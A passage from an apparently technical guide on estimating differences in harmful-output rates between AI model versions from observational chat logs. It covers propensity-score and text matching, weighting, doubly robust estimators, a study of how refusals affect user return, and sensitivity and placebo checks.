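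Overlap weights also change the target mix, though less abruptly than trimming, by giving more weight to prompts that could easily have gone to either version. In medicine, these are often the patients whose doctors were unsure which treatment was better, and Lu and colleagues argue that evidence about such patients is especially useful. The argument is weaker for prompts, because a score near 0.5 may only mean that a router had little basis for choosing between the versions, and a developer may care most about the prompts that the router nearly always sent to one version.

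Lu and colleagues recommend describing the weighted population in a table before looking at any outcomes. For prompts, the table should show the share of each risky topic, language and jailbreak type before and after weighting. They also recommend comparing the overlap estimate with the estimate for the full population. A large gap, like the one between −0.10 and −0.29 points in the router example, suggests that overlap is poor or that the effect varies by type of prompt.

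Using fewer or coarser covariates keeps all the prompts but relies on a stronger assumption. An analyst might merge forty topics into eight, or summarise an embedding with twenty numbers instead of a thousand. This works if the lost detail helped predict which version received a prompt but not whether the output was harmful. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for methods that remove information about who received the treatment while keeping the covariates needed to prevent bias. In the router example, the risk covariate causes the poor overlap, but it is also the reason for adjusting, and leaving it out makes the new version look nearly nine times as harmful as the old one.

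When the risky prompts have too little overlap, it is better to publish an uncertain estimate for them alongside the precise estimate for the other prompts. The analyst should also report how many prompts of each kind the method dropped or gave almost no weight, and how often each version responded harmfully to them. If either version can still be run, collecting a few thousand new responses to those kinds of prompt would help more than any reweighting of the logs.

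## Matching on the propensity score or on the prompts themselves

Propensity-score matching reduces everything recorded about a prompt to one number, so it can pair prompts that have little in common besides that number. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that researchers should match on the covariates themselves. By their count, more than 141,000 scholarly articles had used or mentioned propensity-score matching.

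### Prompts that share a score but little else

Suppose two logs together contain 1,000 prompts of each of four kinds: English medical, English malware, German medical and German malware. The odds that a prompt went to the new version are three times as high for German prompts as for English ones, and three times as high for malware prompts as for medical ones.

| Kind of prompt | Propensity score | New version: prompts | Old version: prompts |
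|---|---|---|---|
| English medical | 0.25 | 250 | 750 |
| English malware | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| German medical | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| German malware | 0.75 | 750 | 250 |

If the analyst pairs these prompts one to one with no limit on how far apart their scores can be, every prompt is paired, and malware still makes up 62.5% of the new version's prompts and 37.5% of the old version's. Analysts therefore set a caliper, the largest difference in scores allowed within a pair. A common choice is 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log odds. Here that allows only pairs with equal scores, which leaves 1,500 pairs, and malware makes up half of the prompts from each version.

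However, an English malware prompt and a German medical prompt both have a score of 0.5, so the method treats them as a perfect match. If the analyst randomly pairs prompts that have this score, about half of the 1,000 pairs will match a malware prompt with a medical one. These mismatches cancel out as long as the analyst keeps every pair, because the malware prompt comes from the new version in about 250 of them and from the old version in the other 250 or so.

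Suppose the analyst keeps only 100 of those 1,000 pairs, chosen without regard to topic. The two versions' malware shares will typically differ by about 5 percentage points, and in about 16% of such samples they will differ by at least 10. If both versions respond harmfully to 40% of malware prompts and 2% of medical ones, a 10-point gap creates a false difference of 3.8 points in their overall harmful-output rates. These false differences average out to zero over many samples, but an auditor with only one sample can't average them out.

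Matching on topic would keep the shares equal however many pairs the analyst dropped. It would also reduce the standard error for 100 pairs from 5.7 to 5.1 points. As with blocking, this gain almost disappears when harm is rare. Losing the other 900 pairs matters much more, because it more than triples the standard error.

With only two covariates, the propensity score has no advantage over matching exactly on topic and language. Exact matching also produces 1,500 pairs, and none of them pairs a malware prompt with a medical one.

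### Why stricter matching can make the groups less alike

King and Nielsen start with the choices an analyst makes after matching. If the matched groups still differ, the analyst can adjust for the difference with a regression, but reasonable regressions can give different estimates. In the sample with a 10-point gap in malware, a regression that omits topic would give a difference of 3.8 points between the versions, and one that includes topic would give roughly zero. King and Nielsen call this model dependence. It leads to bias when analysts choose the result they prefer, even unconsciously. For example, if they choose the largest of several estimates, their result will be too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

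Closer matches limit this disagreement. King and Nielsen prove that, for two models that fit the data about equally well,

difference between their estimates ≤ (K₁ + K₂) × (average distance to the nearest counterpart) + h

K₁ and K₂ limit how fast each model's predictions can change with the covariates, and h is the most the models can disagree where data are plentiful. The formula gives an upper bound, so the actual disagreement may be much smaller.

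Units with the same propensity score can have different covariates, so even perfect matching on the score imitates only a completely randomised experiment, which makes the groups alike on average. Exact matching on the covariates imitates a fully blocked experiment, which balances the measured covariates exactly and is usually more precise.

Exact matches are rare when covariates are continuous or numerous, so King and Nielsen recommend methods that approximate them. Coarsened exact matching sorts the covariates into bins, such as bands of risk score, and discards any bin with prompts from only one version. It then weights the old version's prompts so that each bin has the same share in both logs. This is blocking applied to existing data. Mahalanobis matching instead pairs prompts by their distance on all the covariates, allowing for each covariate's spread and for correlations:

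distance = √[(x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)]

where x and y list the covariates of two prompts and S is the covariance matrix of the data. Either method becomes exact matching when the analyst sets its tolerance to zero.

Tightening the caliper on a propensity score improves the matches at first, because it removes pairs whose scores are far apart, such as a German prompt about malware paired with an English prompt about medicine. Eventually all the remaining pairs have nearly equal scores. The small gaps that are left might come from a minor covariate such as the time of day, and they are almost unrelated to whether the topics match. Dropping the pairs with the largest gaps is then close to dropping pairs at random.

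Random dropping increases imbalance. King and Nielsen's smallest example has two perfectly balanced groups, each with one man and one woman. If a researcher removes one person from each group at random, half the time the remaining pair is a man and a woman. The expected squared difference between two groups' averages is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so halving the number of pairs doubles it. Beyond a certain point, then, matching more strictly on the score makes the covariates match less well, which King and Nielsen call the propensity-score-matching paradox. Mahalanobis matching can also reach such a point, but much later, because its distance includes topic and language directly.

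### The simulations and the Kenyan data

King and Nielsen tested the argument on artificial data. They combined 25 closely matched pairs, a randomised experiment with 50 people, and 50 further controls who resembled nobody in the treated group. Mahalanobis matching and propensity-score matching both removed those 50 controls first. Mahalanobis matching then removed the randomised participants before the closely matched pairs, while propensity-score matching removed people from both sets in no clear order.

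In a second simulation, they fitted 512 different regressions to each matched dataset. As either method dropped more pairs, the estimates at first moved closer together. This continued with Mahalanobis matching, but with score matching the estimates later spread out sharply. The largest of the 512 estimates moved towards the true effect under both methods, but under score matching it then rose far above it.

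King and Nielsen also reanalysed two published studies. One measured the effect of a civic-education programme on 3,141 Kenyans, and the other tested whether sudden cuts in foreign aid lead to armed conflict. By their measure, score matching left the groups in the Kenyan study less alike than in the raw data, but made those in the aid study more alike. In both studies, each further tightening of the match increased the imbalance. A caliper of a quarter of a standard deviation, which many textbooks recommend, did not help in either. They found similar patterns in almost all of more than 20 unpublished datasets, but readers can't check those results because King and Nielsen promised the owners not to share the data.

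Anyone can check the Kenyan result, because IQSS, the Harvard institute where King works, published the data and code in a guide to its matching software. In the guide's analysis, the two groups became less alike and estimates from 100 regressions moved further apart as more pairs were dropped. The analysis used energy distance to measure balance, so the result doesn't depend on King and Nielsen's own measure.

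In IQSS's balance table, propensity scores within a pair differed by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, but ages differed by 1.03. If ages followed a bell curve, randomly chosen pairs would differ by an average of 1.13, so matching on the score hardly made the paired people closer in age. Yet the two groups' average ages differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, because the age differences within pairs mostly cancelled out.

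The first round of score matching improved balance as measured by standardised differences, the usual method. Before matching, one covariate had a difference of 0.36 and four others were above 0.1, although IQSS describes the raw data as already well balanced. After matching, no covariate was above 0.1. Balance got worse on King and Nielsen's measure because it averages the distance from each person to the nearest person in the other group. That distance tends to grow whenever the sample shrinks, and matching had dropped 447 people.

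### What the replies change

Wan (2024) argues in *Propensity Score Matching* that the extra imbalance is due only to chance. A mismatch within a pair is as likely to go one way as the other, so it doesn't bias the estimated effect. King and Nielsen's measure counts every mismatch as positive, so its average can't be zero even when the mismatches cancel out.

Wan simulated 5,000 datasets of 1,500 people each. With a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the log odds, the average imbalance was close to zero, and it stayed there when Wan made the caliper a thousand times narrower. The average effect estimate was also nearly correct, even when the outcome model omitted important covariates. But as the caliper narrowed past 0.2, the share of datasets with a standardised difference above 0.1 rose again. Wan is right that the method isn't biased on average, but the same simulation supports King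 and Nielsen's warning about any single dataset. Their disagreement matters little in practice if analysts follow Wan's advice not to go below 0.2 when the covariates already balance.

Wan also objects to judging a method by the largest of 512 estimates, since picking the largest would bias the results of a randomised trial too. An auditor can avoid this bias by choosing the outcome model before restoring the harm labels. The chosen model may still be wrong, so a result that changes a lot under other reasonable models deserves less trust.

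Jann (2017), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Be Used for Matching*, responds to an early draft of King and Nielsen's paper. Jann accepts most of the argument but says it applies mainly to one-to-one matching in which each control can be used only once. That method throws away good matches. Kernel matching keeps them by comparing each treated person with a weighted average of all controls with similar scores.

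Jann tested this on samples from the Swiss census, comparing the occupational prestige of foreign residents and Swiss nationals of similar age, sex and education. Estimates from kernel matching on the score varied much less than those from pairing each person with the nearest neighbour by Mahalanobis distance. The choice of algorithm affected precision more than the choice between scores and covariates did. Score matching remained somewhat biased even in large samples because the model for the scores was too simple.

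In the four-kinds example, comparing each new-version prompt with all the old-version prompts that have the same score solves the problem of crossed pairs. In both logs, half of the prompts with a score of 0.5 are about malware, so the averages balance exactly. The old version's prompts then have weights of 1/3, 1 and 3, which are the weights e/(1 − e) that give the result for the new version's prompt mix.

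This is also why King and Nielsen say their results don't necessarily apply to most other uses of propensity scores, such as weighting, stratification or regression adjustment. Those methods can keep every prompt, so they don't have to choose one match from many prompts with the same score and discard the rest.

### Whether ordinary calipers go too far

Ripollone (2019), in *Exploration of structural and statistical biases in the application of propensity score matching*, looked for the paradox in medical insurance data. One dataset covered 49,919 older patients who had started a painkiller, and the other covered 886,996 pregnancies. Ripollone varied the number of covariates, the share of people taking the drug and the matching method, which gave 36 scenarios. With propensity score matching, calipers of 0.01 to 0.05 always stopped the pruning near the point of lowest imbalance. Imbalance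 rose in some scenarios, particularly those with more covariates, but only when pruning continued past the point where these calipers stopped it.

These results differ from King and Nielsen's partly because Ripollone's groups were less alike at the start, so there was more imbalance for removing the worst pairs to correct. Ripollone also measured imbalance by the difference between group averages, where mismatches in opposite directions can cancel out. King and Nielsen report that their conclusions were similar when they used differences in averages on their own data, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference in results.

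The paradox is most likely in data that are already balanced. Ripollone illustrates this with 12 people, four of whom took a drug, with sex and race perfectly balanced between the groups. Everyone has the same propensity score, so any four of the eight controls match equally well, but 54 of the 70 possible choices make the balance worse. A random split between model versions tends to produce similarly balanced logs, so an analyst who matches them on an estimated score and keeps tightening the caliper could make the comparison less fair.

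Checking the balance prevents most of this damage and doesn't require the harm labels. The analyst can start with a wide caliper, narrow it in steps, and plot the number of pairs and the imbalance in the main predictors of harm at each step. When the imbalance stops falling, the analyst should keep the widest caliper that reached that level.

King and Nielsen read 230 articles that applied score matching, and only 6% repeatedly checked the balance and revised the match. When they tried an automatic version of that procedure, the results barely changed. But their version revised the model for the scores, which doesn't help once the scores are nearly equal, whereas the plot shows when to stop dropping pairs.

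### The costs of matching on covariates

Coarsened exact matching can compare versions only within bins that contain prompts from both. Forty topics, ten languages, five levels of risk and a yes-or-no jailbreak label make 4,000 bins. A log of 10,000 prompts would average 2.5 per bin, and many bins would contain only one version. Ripollone found that the method greatly improved balance in the insurance data but could discard so many patients that both bias and variance increased.

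Mahalanobis matching can also struggle with many covariates. In Ripollone's painkiller data, it balanced the groups less well than score matching when there were many covariates, and in one scenario it left them less alike than before matching. But in the pregnancy data, which had 20 covariates, it did better than score matching.

Its automatic scaling can also suit prompts poorly. If the covariates are uncorrelated, two prompts that differ on a property found in 1% of prompts are about 10 units apart, compared with 2 units for a property found in half. A rare language therefore counts as much as an equally rare jailbreak. King and Nielsen advise rescaling covariates according to how strongly they affect the outcome, which for harmful output means giving most weight to topic, risk score and jailbreak type.

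### Matching the text of the prompts

An auditor can also match prompts on their wording. Exact duplicates are the closest matches because they share every property of the text, including unrecorded ones. The users may still differ. The same sentence can also mean something else later in a conversation, so matching opening messages is safer. Duplicates aren't typical prompts, either. In public logs they include greetings and jailbreaks copied from the internet, so a comparison based on them applies only to that mix.

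To use more of the log, the auditor needs a measure of similarity between texts. Cosine similarity, a common measure, compares two lists of numbers, such as the texts' word counts or embeddings. It equals 1 when the lists are proportional. For word counts, it equals 0 when the texts share no words.

*Matching with Text Data* (2018) compared 130 ways of matching documents by having people rate the quality of 505 pairs. Cosine distance between word counts was especially closely related to the ratings. The predictions of a model trained on the ratings had a correlation of 0.944 with people's ratings of a different set of pairs. An auditor could therefore have people rate a few hundred pairs of prompts, then train a model on their ratings to estimate the quality of the rest.

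Even the nearest prompt in a large collection may not be very close. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, studied stories that five language models wrote from the same 10,248 prompts. To find out how much of the stories' similarity came from the prompts, Payam compared two models' stories from one prompt with their stories from different but similar prompts. Payam measured convergence as the proportional reduction in distance between stories when the prompt was the same.

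Payam used embeddings to find similar prompts, and the nearest one's similarity averaged 0.67. The main result hardly changed when weighted word counts replaced the embeddings, but it changed a great deal when closer matches were required.

| Minimum similarity of nearest prompt | Prompts kept | Measured convergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 0.397 |
| 0.65 | 6,048 | 0.389 |
| 0.70 | 2,223 | 0.352 |
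| 0.75 | 690 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 383 | 0.174 |

Payam points out that part of this fall may come from a change in which prompts remain. But the matches were also loose. Of 360 pairs of neighbouring prompts checked, only two had nearly equivalent instructions. Loose matches bias Payam's measure in one direction, because different prompts generally produce more distant stories. In a comparison of harmful-output rates, the errors from loose matches can cancel out, but only if neither version's prompts are systematically riskier than the prompts they are matched with.

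Matching on both topics and propensity scores makes such systematic differences less likely. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) match documents on their mix of topics and on the probability that a document with that content received the treatment. With the four kinds of prompt, matching on topic would stop a malware prompt from being paired with a medical one. Matching on the score would then separate malware prompts whose details made them more likely to reach one version from other malware prompts. Nielsen is also one of the two critics of score matching, and Roberts and Stewart say in a summary of the method that newer kinds of text matching may suit some questions better.

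All of these methods can miss a small change in wording that reverses a prompt's intent. "How do I detect a keylogger on my girlfriend's laptop?" and "How do I install a keylogger on my girlfriend's laptop?" share a topic and nine of their ten words, so their cosine similarity on word counts is 0.9. If users of the new version asked the second question more often, text matching would make the new version look more harmful than it is. The auditor should require paired prompts to have the same risk label, then have people read a sample of pairs, without seeing the versions or responses, and judge whether the two requests are equally dangerous rather than just similar.

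### Unmatched and reused prompts

In the four-kinds example, the old version answered only 250 German malware prompts, so one-to-one matching leaves 500 of the new version's 750 without a partner. German malware prompts make up 37.5% of the new version's log but only 16.7% of its matched prompts. As with trimming, the result no longer describes the new version's prompt mix, so the auditor should report on the unmatched prompts separately.

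The analyst can restore the mix by reusing old-version prompts. Each of the 250 German malware prompts would then be used about three times, so a harmful response to one of them would count about three times. With the weights of 1/3, 1 and 3, the old version's effective sample size falls from 2,000 to 1,200.

Nearest-neighbour matching can reuse prompts more heavily, because some prompts are close to many others. Payam's 30,744 matches used only 7,617 different prompts, and allowing for this made the standard errors 9% to 17% larger. An auditor should report how often the most heavily used prompt appears and treat pairs that share a prompt as a cluster. The ordinary bootstrap isn't a reliable alternative, because in Jann's simulation it gave clearly biased standard errors for nearest-neighbour matching, though it mostly worked for kernel matching.

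### When score matching is good enough

Score matching is reasonable when the two logs differ substantially, there are too many covariates to bin, and thousands of pairs remain after matching. *Applied comparison of large‐scale propensity score matching and cardinality matching* matched patients on scores based on a very large set of candidate covariates. No covariate remained imbalanced in the full study population. Imbalance was greater in smaller subsamples, both with score matching and with cardinality matching, which looks for the largest matched sample that meets preset balance limits. King and Nielsen also consider score matching easier to defend in very large samples.

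For harmful output, the number of matched pairs among risky prompts matters more than the total. Ten thousand pairs of ordinary prompts won't make up for having only 80 pairs of jailbreaks. The auditor can protect the most important comparisons by matching exactly on risk label, jailbreak type and language, and using the propensity score only for the remaining covariates. King and Nielsen warn that exact matching first makes the paradox appear sooner, because less imbalance is left for the score to remove. The auditor should therefore choose the caliper after the exact matching.

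If the developer assigned versions at random, blocking is better than score matching. Score matching is also a poor choice with only a few hundred pairs, or for separate results by topic if the analyst matched all topics together. Jann points out that subgroup results are valid only if the analyst matches within each subgroup. In the four-kinds example, German makes up a third of the malware prompts on both sides when all 1,500 pairs remain, but if the analyst drops pairs at random, the two shares can differ by chance.

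For estimating a single overall difference, weighting or stratifying by propensity score usually makes better use of the logs than matching pairs. But pairs are easier for an outsider to inspect, because an auditor can print fifty of them and let a reader judge whether the prompts are alike.

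## Combining weights with outcome models, and testing for hidden differences

Propensity-score matching discards prompts that have no match, and the matched sets can still differ in important ways. An auditor can instead keep the whole log and either weight the prompts so that the covariates are balanced between versions or predict how each version would have answered the other's prompts. Doubly robust estimators do both. None of these methods removes differences that aren't reflected in the covariates, so the auditor also has to look for signs of such differences.

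### Weights that make the covariates agree

Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, proposed choosing the balance first and the weights second. The analyst lists the averages that must agree, such as the share of jailbreaks and the mean risk score. To match the new version's prompt mix, a computer looks for positive weights on the old version's prompts that give exactly those averages while keeping

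Σ w · log(w / q)

as small as possible. Here w is a prompt's weight and q is its starting weight, usually the same for every prompt, and each set of weights adds up to one. The sum is zero if the weights stay at their starting values and grows as they move away, so the method adjusts them no more than the balance requires.

In the opening table, 40% of the new version's prompts are risky. Entropy balancing gives the old version's 1,000 risky prompts 40% of the weight and its 9,000 ordinary prompts the other 60%, so each risky prompt counts six times as much as an ordinary one. The old version's harmful-output rate becomes 2.06%, the same as with standardisation. Unlike blocking, entropy balancing lets the analyst balance forty averages at once without dividing the log into thousands of cells.

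The method guarantees balance only on the averages the analyst lists. If the logs differ only in how often a combination of covariates occurs, such as Portuguese jailbreaks, all the weights stay equal unless the analyst lists that combination separately.

*Entropy balancing is doubly robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2015) proves that entropy balancing works in large samples if either of two conditions holds, provided there is overlap and no hidden difference. One is that the log odds of reaching the new version are a weighted sum of the listed covariates. The other is that the old version's probability of harm is a weighted sum of those covariates, because equal covariate averages then imply equal average risk. The second condition often fails for harm. A jailbreak might add almost nothing to the risk of a cooking question but 20 percentage points to the risk of a malware request, so the list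 should include combinations of jailbreak and topic.

Sometimes no weights can satisfy the list. If the new version's prompts have a mean risk score of 0.4 and none of the old version's scores above 0.3, no weights can raise the old version's mean to 0.4. This failure is a sign of poor overlap, but weights can sometimes satisfy the list even when overlap is poor. Suppose half of the new version's prompts score 0 and half score 0.8, while the old version's scores run from 0 to 0.5. Weights can then produce a mean of 0.4, even though none of the old version's prompts is as risky as the new version's riskier half. Adding the mean squared score to the list reveals the problem, because the new version's is 0.32 and the old version's can't exceed 0.25. Hainmueller also warns that a few prompts may receive very large weights, so the analyst should still check the effective sample size.

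### Predicting harm from the prompt

Outcome regression uses no propensity scores. The analyst fits one model that predicts harm from the covariates for the old version, Ô(v), and another for the new version, N̂(v). Both models then make a prediction for all n prompts in the target mix:

difference = (1/n) Σ [N̂(v) − Ô(v)]

For the two kinds of prompt in the opening table and the pooled mix, this gives −0.29 points, the same as blocking and weighting. With many covariates, the result depends on the outcome models. If the old version never received a certain kind of prompt, its outcome model still makes a prediction for that kind, based on other kinds of prompt.

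The simulations in *G-computation, propensity score-based methods, and targeted maximum likelihood estimator for causal inference* supported including every covariate that affects the outcome, even those unrelated to who received the treatment. They used good overlap and correctly specified models, so they don't show how the method performs when the harm model is wrong.

### Why one correct model is enough

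The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome models' predictions and uses propensity weights to correct their errors. Let T be 1 if the new version answered and 0 if the old one did, and let Y be 1 if the response was harmful. The formula in *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (2026) can be rearranged as

difference = (1/n) Σ { N̂(v) − Ô(v) + T · [Y − N̂(v)] / e(v) − (1 − T) · [Y − Ô(v)] / [1 − e(v)] }

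The first two terms are the outcome-regression estimate. The remaining terms are the prediction errors on the responses each version actually gave, weighted to represent the pooled mix.

If the outcome models are right, their errors average zero for every kind of prompt, so the weights don't matter. If the propensity scores are right, the weighted errors measure how far off the predictions are across the whole mix of prompts, and adding them to the predictions corrects for this. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) gives this argument for a yes-or-no outcome.

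The opening table can show all four cases. The wrong outcome models leave out risk and predict each version's raw rate, 1.63% or 0.59%, for every prompt. The wrong propensity scores are the shrunken ones from earlier, 0.433 and 0.7 instead of 0.4 and 0.8.

| Outcome models | Propensity scores | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | −0.29 points |
| Wrong | Right | −0.29 points |
| Right | Wrong | −0.29 points |
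| Wrong | Wrong | +0.28 points |

In the second row, the outcome models alone would make the new version look 1.04 points worse. The corrections subtract 0.59 points from the new version's rate and add 0.74 to the old version's. In the last row, the estimator is slightly worse than weighting alone, which gives +0.25. Zhao and Percival repeat a warning from Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer that combining two bad models can amplify the bias.

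In practice both models are a little wrong. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that the bias depends on the product of their errors. For the new version's rate, with ê as the estimated score, it is

bias = average of [e(v)/ê(v) − 1] · [N(v) − N̂(v)]

If the propensity scores and the outcome predictions are each off by about 10%, the estimated harmful-output rate is off by only about 1%. But the scores and predictions are based on the same covariates, so a hidden difference can make both wrong at once.

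Cross-fitting keeps flexible models from predicting labels they have memorised. The analyst divides the prompts into, for example, five parts and predicts each part with models trained on the other four. Without this step, a model can reproduce its training labels so closely that the errors nearly vanish, leaving nothing for the weights to correct. Each user's prompts should stay in one part, because otherwise a model can train on near-duplicates of the prompts it will predict.

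In a simulation in *Doubly Robust Estimation and Inference for Longitudinal Win Probabilities with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026), 95% intervals from an overfitted decision tree never contained the true value, even with 5,000 people. Cross-fitting raised their coverage to about 95%, but it made little difference when the models were simple and correct. Ellul, Carlin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal machine learning methods and use of sample splitting*, found that cross-fitting mattered more for standard errors than for estimates. Cross-fitting can't compensate for missing overlap or inaccurate models, as *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) points out.

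### Rare harms leave little to learn from

In the opening table, only 59 of the old version's 10,000 responses are harmful, and nine of those are responses to ordinary prompts. With five-fold cross-fitting, each model trains on about 47 of the 59. If none of those 47 came from a Portuguese prompt, ordinary logistic regression will push the predicted risk for Portuguese towards zero, a problem known as separation.

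*Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* used Firth's regression for an outcome with a rate of about 0.1%. This method adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite but also pulls low rates upwards. With no covariates, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a harmful and half a harmless response, which would raise the new version's rate on ordinary prompts from 0.050% to 0.058%. In a doubly robust estimate, accurate propensity weights would correct this upward bias.

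But the correction is noisy when harm is rare. If the old version responds harmfully to a prompt with a propensity score of 0.98, that response has a weight of 50. In a pooled log of 20,000 prompts, that one response adds 0.25 percentage points to the old version's rate, nearly as much as the estimated difference. *Augmented match weighted estimators for average treatment effects* (2023) gives the same general warning about scores near zero or one.

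Jin and Syrgkanis measured this trade-off in their summarisation benchmark, where the outcome was a quality score rather than a rare harm. The doubly robust correction raised the error from 0.084 to 0.161 for a model trained only on a few hundred randomised observations, but lowered it from 0.048 to 0.039 for one trained on 20,000 biased log entries. A developer could therefore train the harm predictor on a larger source, such as logs from earlier versions, and use the logs from the two versions being compared for the correction. With only a few dozen harmful responses per version, standardising over a few strong predictors is probably easier to defend.

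### A worked case: what refusals do to users

Kireyev's refusal study is the most complete recent example of these methods on chat logs. It estimates how a refusal by one model affects whether the user writes again, rather than comparing model versions, so its propensity score is the probability of a refusal.

Kireyev adjusted for the first message's embedding and moderation score, kept only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, and analysed each combination of model and conversation pool separately with four estimators.

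| Estimator | How it makes conversations comparable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score matching | Pairs prompts with moderation scores within 0.1 | Can pair unrelated requests |
| Embedding and score matching | Pairs prompts with similar text and scores | Uses only part of the log |
| Doubly robust | Combines weights and predictions, with cross-fitting | Extrapolates where overlap is poor |
| Trimmed doubly robust | Does the same for propensity scores of 0.1 to 0.9 | Covers fewer kinds of prompt |

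Kireyev wanted the effect on conversations that the model had actually refused, which needs only one outcome model. In the terms of a version comparison, the equivalent is the difference on the new version's prompt mix:

difference = (1/n(N)) Σ { T · [Y − Ô(v)] − (1 − T) · [e(v) / (1 − e(v))] · [Y − Ô(v)] }

where n(N) is the number of prompts the new version answered. Kireyev traces this calculation for the request for a cartoon episode about hypnosis. One user left after a refusal, although the model predicted a 29.3% chance of another message had it complied, so that conversation contributes −0.293 before the division. Another user received the episode and also left, against a prediction of 37.1%. With a weight of 0.99, that conversation contributes +0.367. The pair nearly cancels, as it should when both users left.

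The two conversations had identical first messages but estimated refusal probabilities of 0.56 and 0.50, because cross-fitting used different training data for each. The model had refused that text nine times out of ten. Even with 36,410 conversations, a flexible propensity model can be far off for an individual prompt.

The main results include only combinations of model and pool with at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 among the refused conversations, and a 95% interval no wider than 12 points. Thirteen of the 19 combinations met these criteria. Five of the others had too few refusals. In the sixth, Llama-2-13b-chat refused so predictably that few comparable prompts received an answer.

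The width rule treated conversations as independent. Once Kireyev allowed for repeated users and near-duplicate prompts, four of the 13 had intervals wider than 12 points, and one interval widened from 4 points to 28. An auditor using such a rule should apply it to the clustered interval.

Adjustment shrank Koala-13b's estimate from −21 points to −3, with an interval from −6.4 to +0.2. Seven of the 13 estimates showed a clear loss of users, of 3 to 17 points, and the other six were compatible with no effect. The doubly robust estimates generally agreed with the trimmed and embedding-matched ones, but every method relied on the assumption of no hidden differences, so their agreement isn't evidence for it.

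Kireyev acknowledges that the embedding may miss writing style or signs of a jailbreak. The results cover only refused, risky, English prompts on two research platforms that attract enthusiasts. One platform's log has no dates, user identifiers or sampling settings. The study treats all refusals as one event, although the estimated effect for GPT-4 Turbo was −16.6 points for short refusals and −9.6 for long ones. The refusal labels contain errors, and relabelling with a second classifier changed Vicuna-13b's estimate from −7.1 to −1.8 points.

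The study relies on chance from the model's random sampling. This doesn't apply to a comparison of versions, because the release date, subscription tier or user determines the version before sampling begins. Finding the same prompt in both logs shows that the logs overlap, but not that chance decided which version received it.

### How much hidden bias would overturn the result

Adjusting on an embedding assumes that the two logs don't differ in any relevant part of the text that the embedding misses, or in anything outside the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) separates these two sources of error. When memory and personal settings are off, a user's intent can affect the response to an opening message only through the words, so measuring the text better could remove much of the hidden difference. In longer conversations, intent also shapes what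 the user writes next.

Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity bounds show how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain a matched result. Suppose two matched prompts have the same recorded covariates, but their odds of reaching the new version differ by up to a factor of Γ. If the versions are equally safe, the probability that the harmful response in a discordant pair came from the old version could be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ) instead of one half. The analyst recalculates McNemar's test with that probability.

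Suppose matching two logs gives 34 discordant pairs. The old version gave the harmful response in 24 of them, and the new version in 10.

| Γ | Largest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden bias) | 0.012 |
| 1.2 | 0.042 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.39 |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.23, which *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds* (2020) calls the sensitivity value. A modest tendency for people with dangerous requests to stay on the old version could therefore explain the apparent improvement. With ten times as many pairs split in the same proportion, the sensitivity value would rise to just under 2, but it could not exceed 2.4, the ratio of 24 to 10, however many such pairs were added.

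For comparison, *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) found a value of 1.34 for its estimate that repeating a school year makes Chilean pupils less likely to repeat another. Kireyev treats results below 1.5 as only suggestive, and reports values above 3 for six of the 13 main estimates.

A high sensitivity value doesn't prove that the estimate is right. For GPT-4o mini on general traffic, matching on the moderation score alone gave an effect of −13.1 points, with a sensitivity value of 4.94. The doubly robust estimate, which also used the embedding, was −1.0 points and compatible with zero. The first estimate had a high sensitivity value even though it left out information about the prompts that Kireyev could measure.

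The bounds can also be too pessimistic. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) explains that Γ limits the worst bias in any pair. If a few pairs involve members of a jailbreak forum and the rest are well matched, a large Γ overstates the overall hidden bias. The 2017 paper considers the average bias instead, while *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) allows a minority of pairs to have unlimited bias.

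### Comparing two periods of one version

A placebo comparison applies the full method where the true difference should be zero. If the old version was in service from January to April, the analyst can treat its January and February outputs as one version and its March and April outputs as another, then use the same covariates, weights and estimator as in the real comparison. This tests whether the adjustment can handle a changing mix of users, whereas running a version against itself on fixed prompts tests the grader and settings.

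If the placebo difference is +0.12 points, more than sampling error would explain, then a difference of +0.15 points between the old and new versions could mostly reflect a change in users. The system prompt and filters must be the same in both placebo periods, or the periods will differ in more than their users. For this reason, the variation that Williams and colleagues found within one version's service isn't a clean placebo result. They also compared raw rates, so their result can't show how much of that variation adjustment would have removed.

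*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a medical study in which older people vaccinated against flu went to hospital less often than unvaccinated people during the flu season. The gap was virtually the same in the placebo period before the season began. The vaccine couldn't have caused that earlier gap, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to start with.

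An earlier period can't reveal a change caused by the release itself, such as publicity that attracts people who want to test the new version's limits. To detect that, the analyst needs a group that didn't receive the new version. *The Role of Placebo Samples in Observational Studies* (2022) gives the example of college graduates, who were unlikely to hold minimum-wage jobs. For a chatbot, the group could be business customers who kept their software on the old version. If their harmful-output rate also jumps in release week, something other than the new version is responsible. However, their users may differ too much from ordinary chatbot users for the analyst to subtract one change from the other.

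### Outcomes that no version change should affect

Another check uses an outcome that hidden differences would affect but the model version can't. Medical researchers call such an outcome a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises choosing outcomes with the same hidden causes as the outcome being studied, and writing down the expected direction of bias beforehand.

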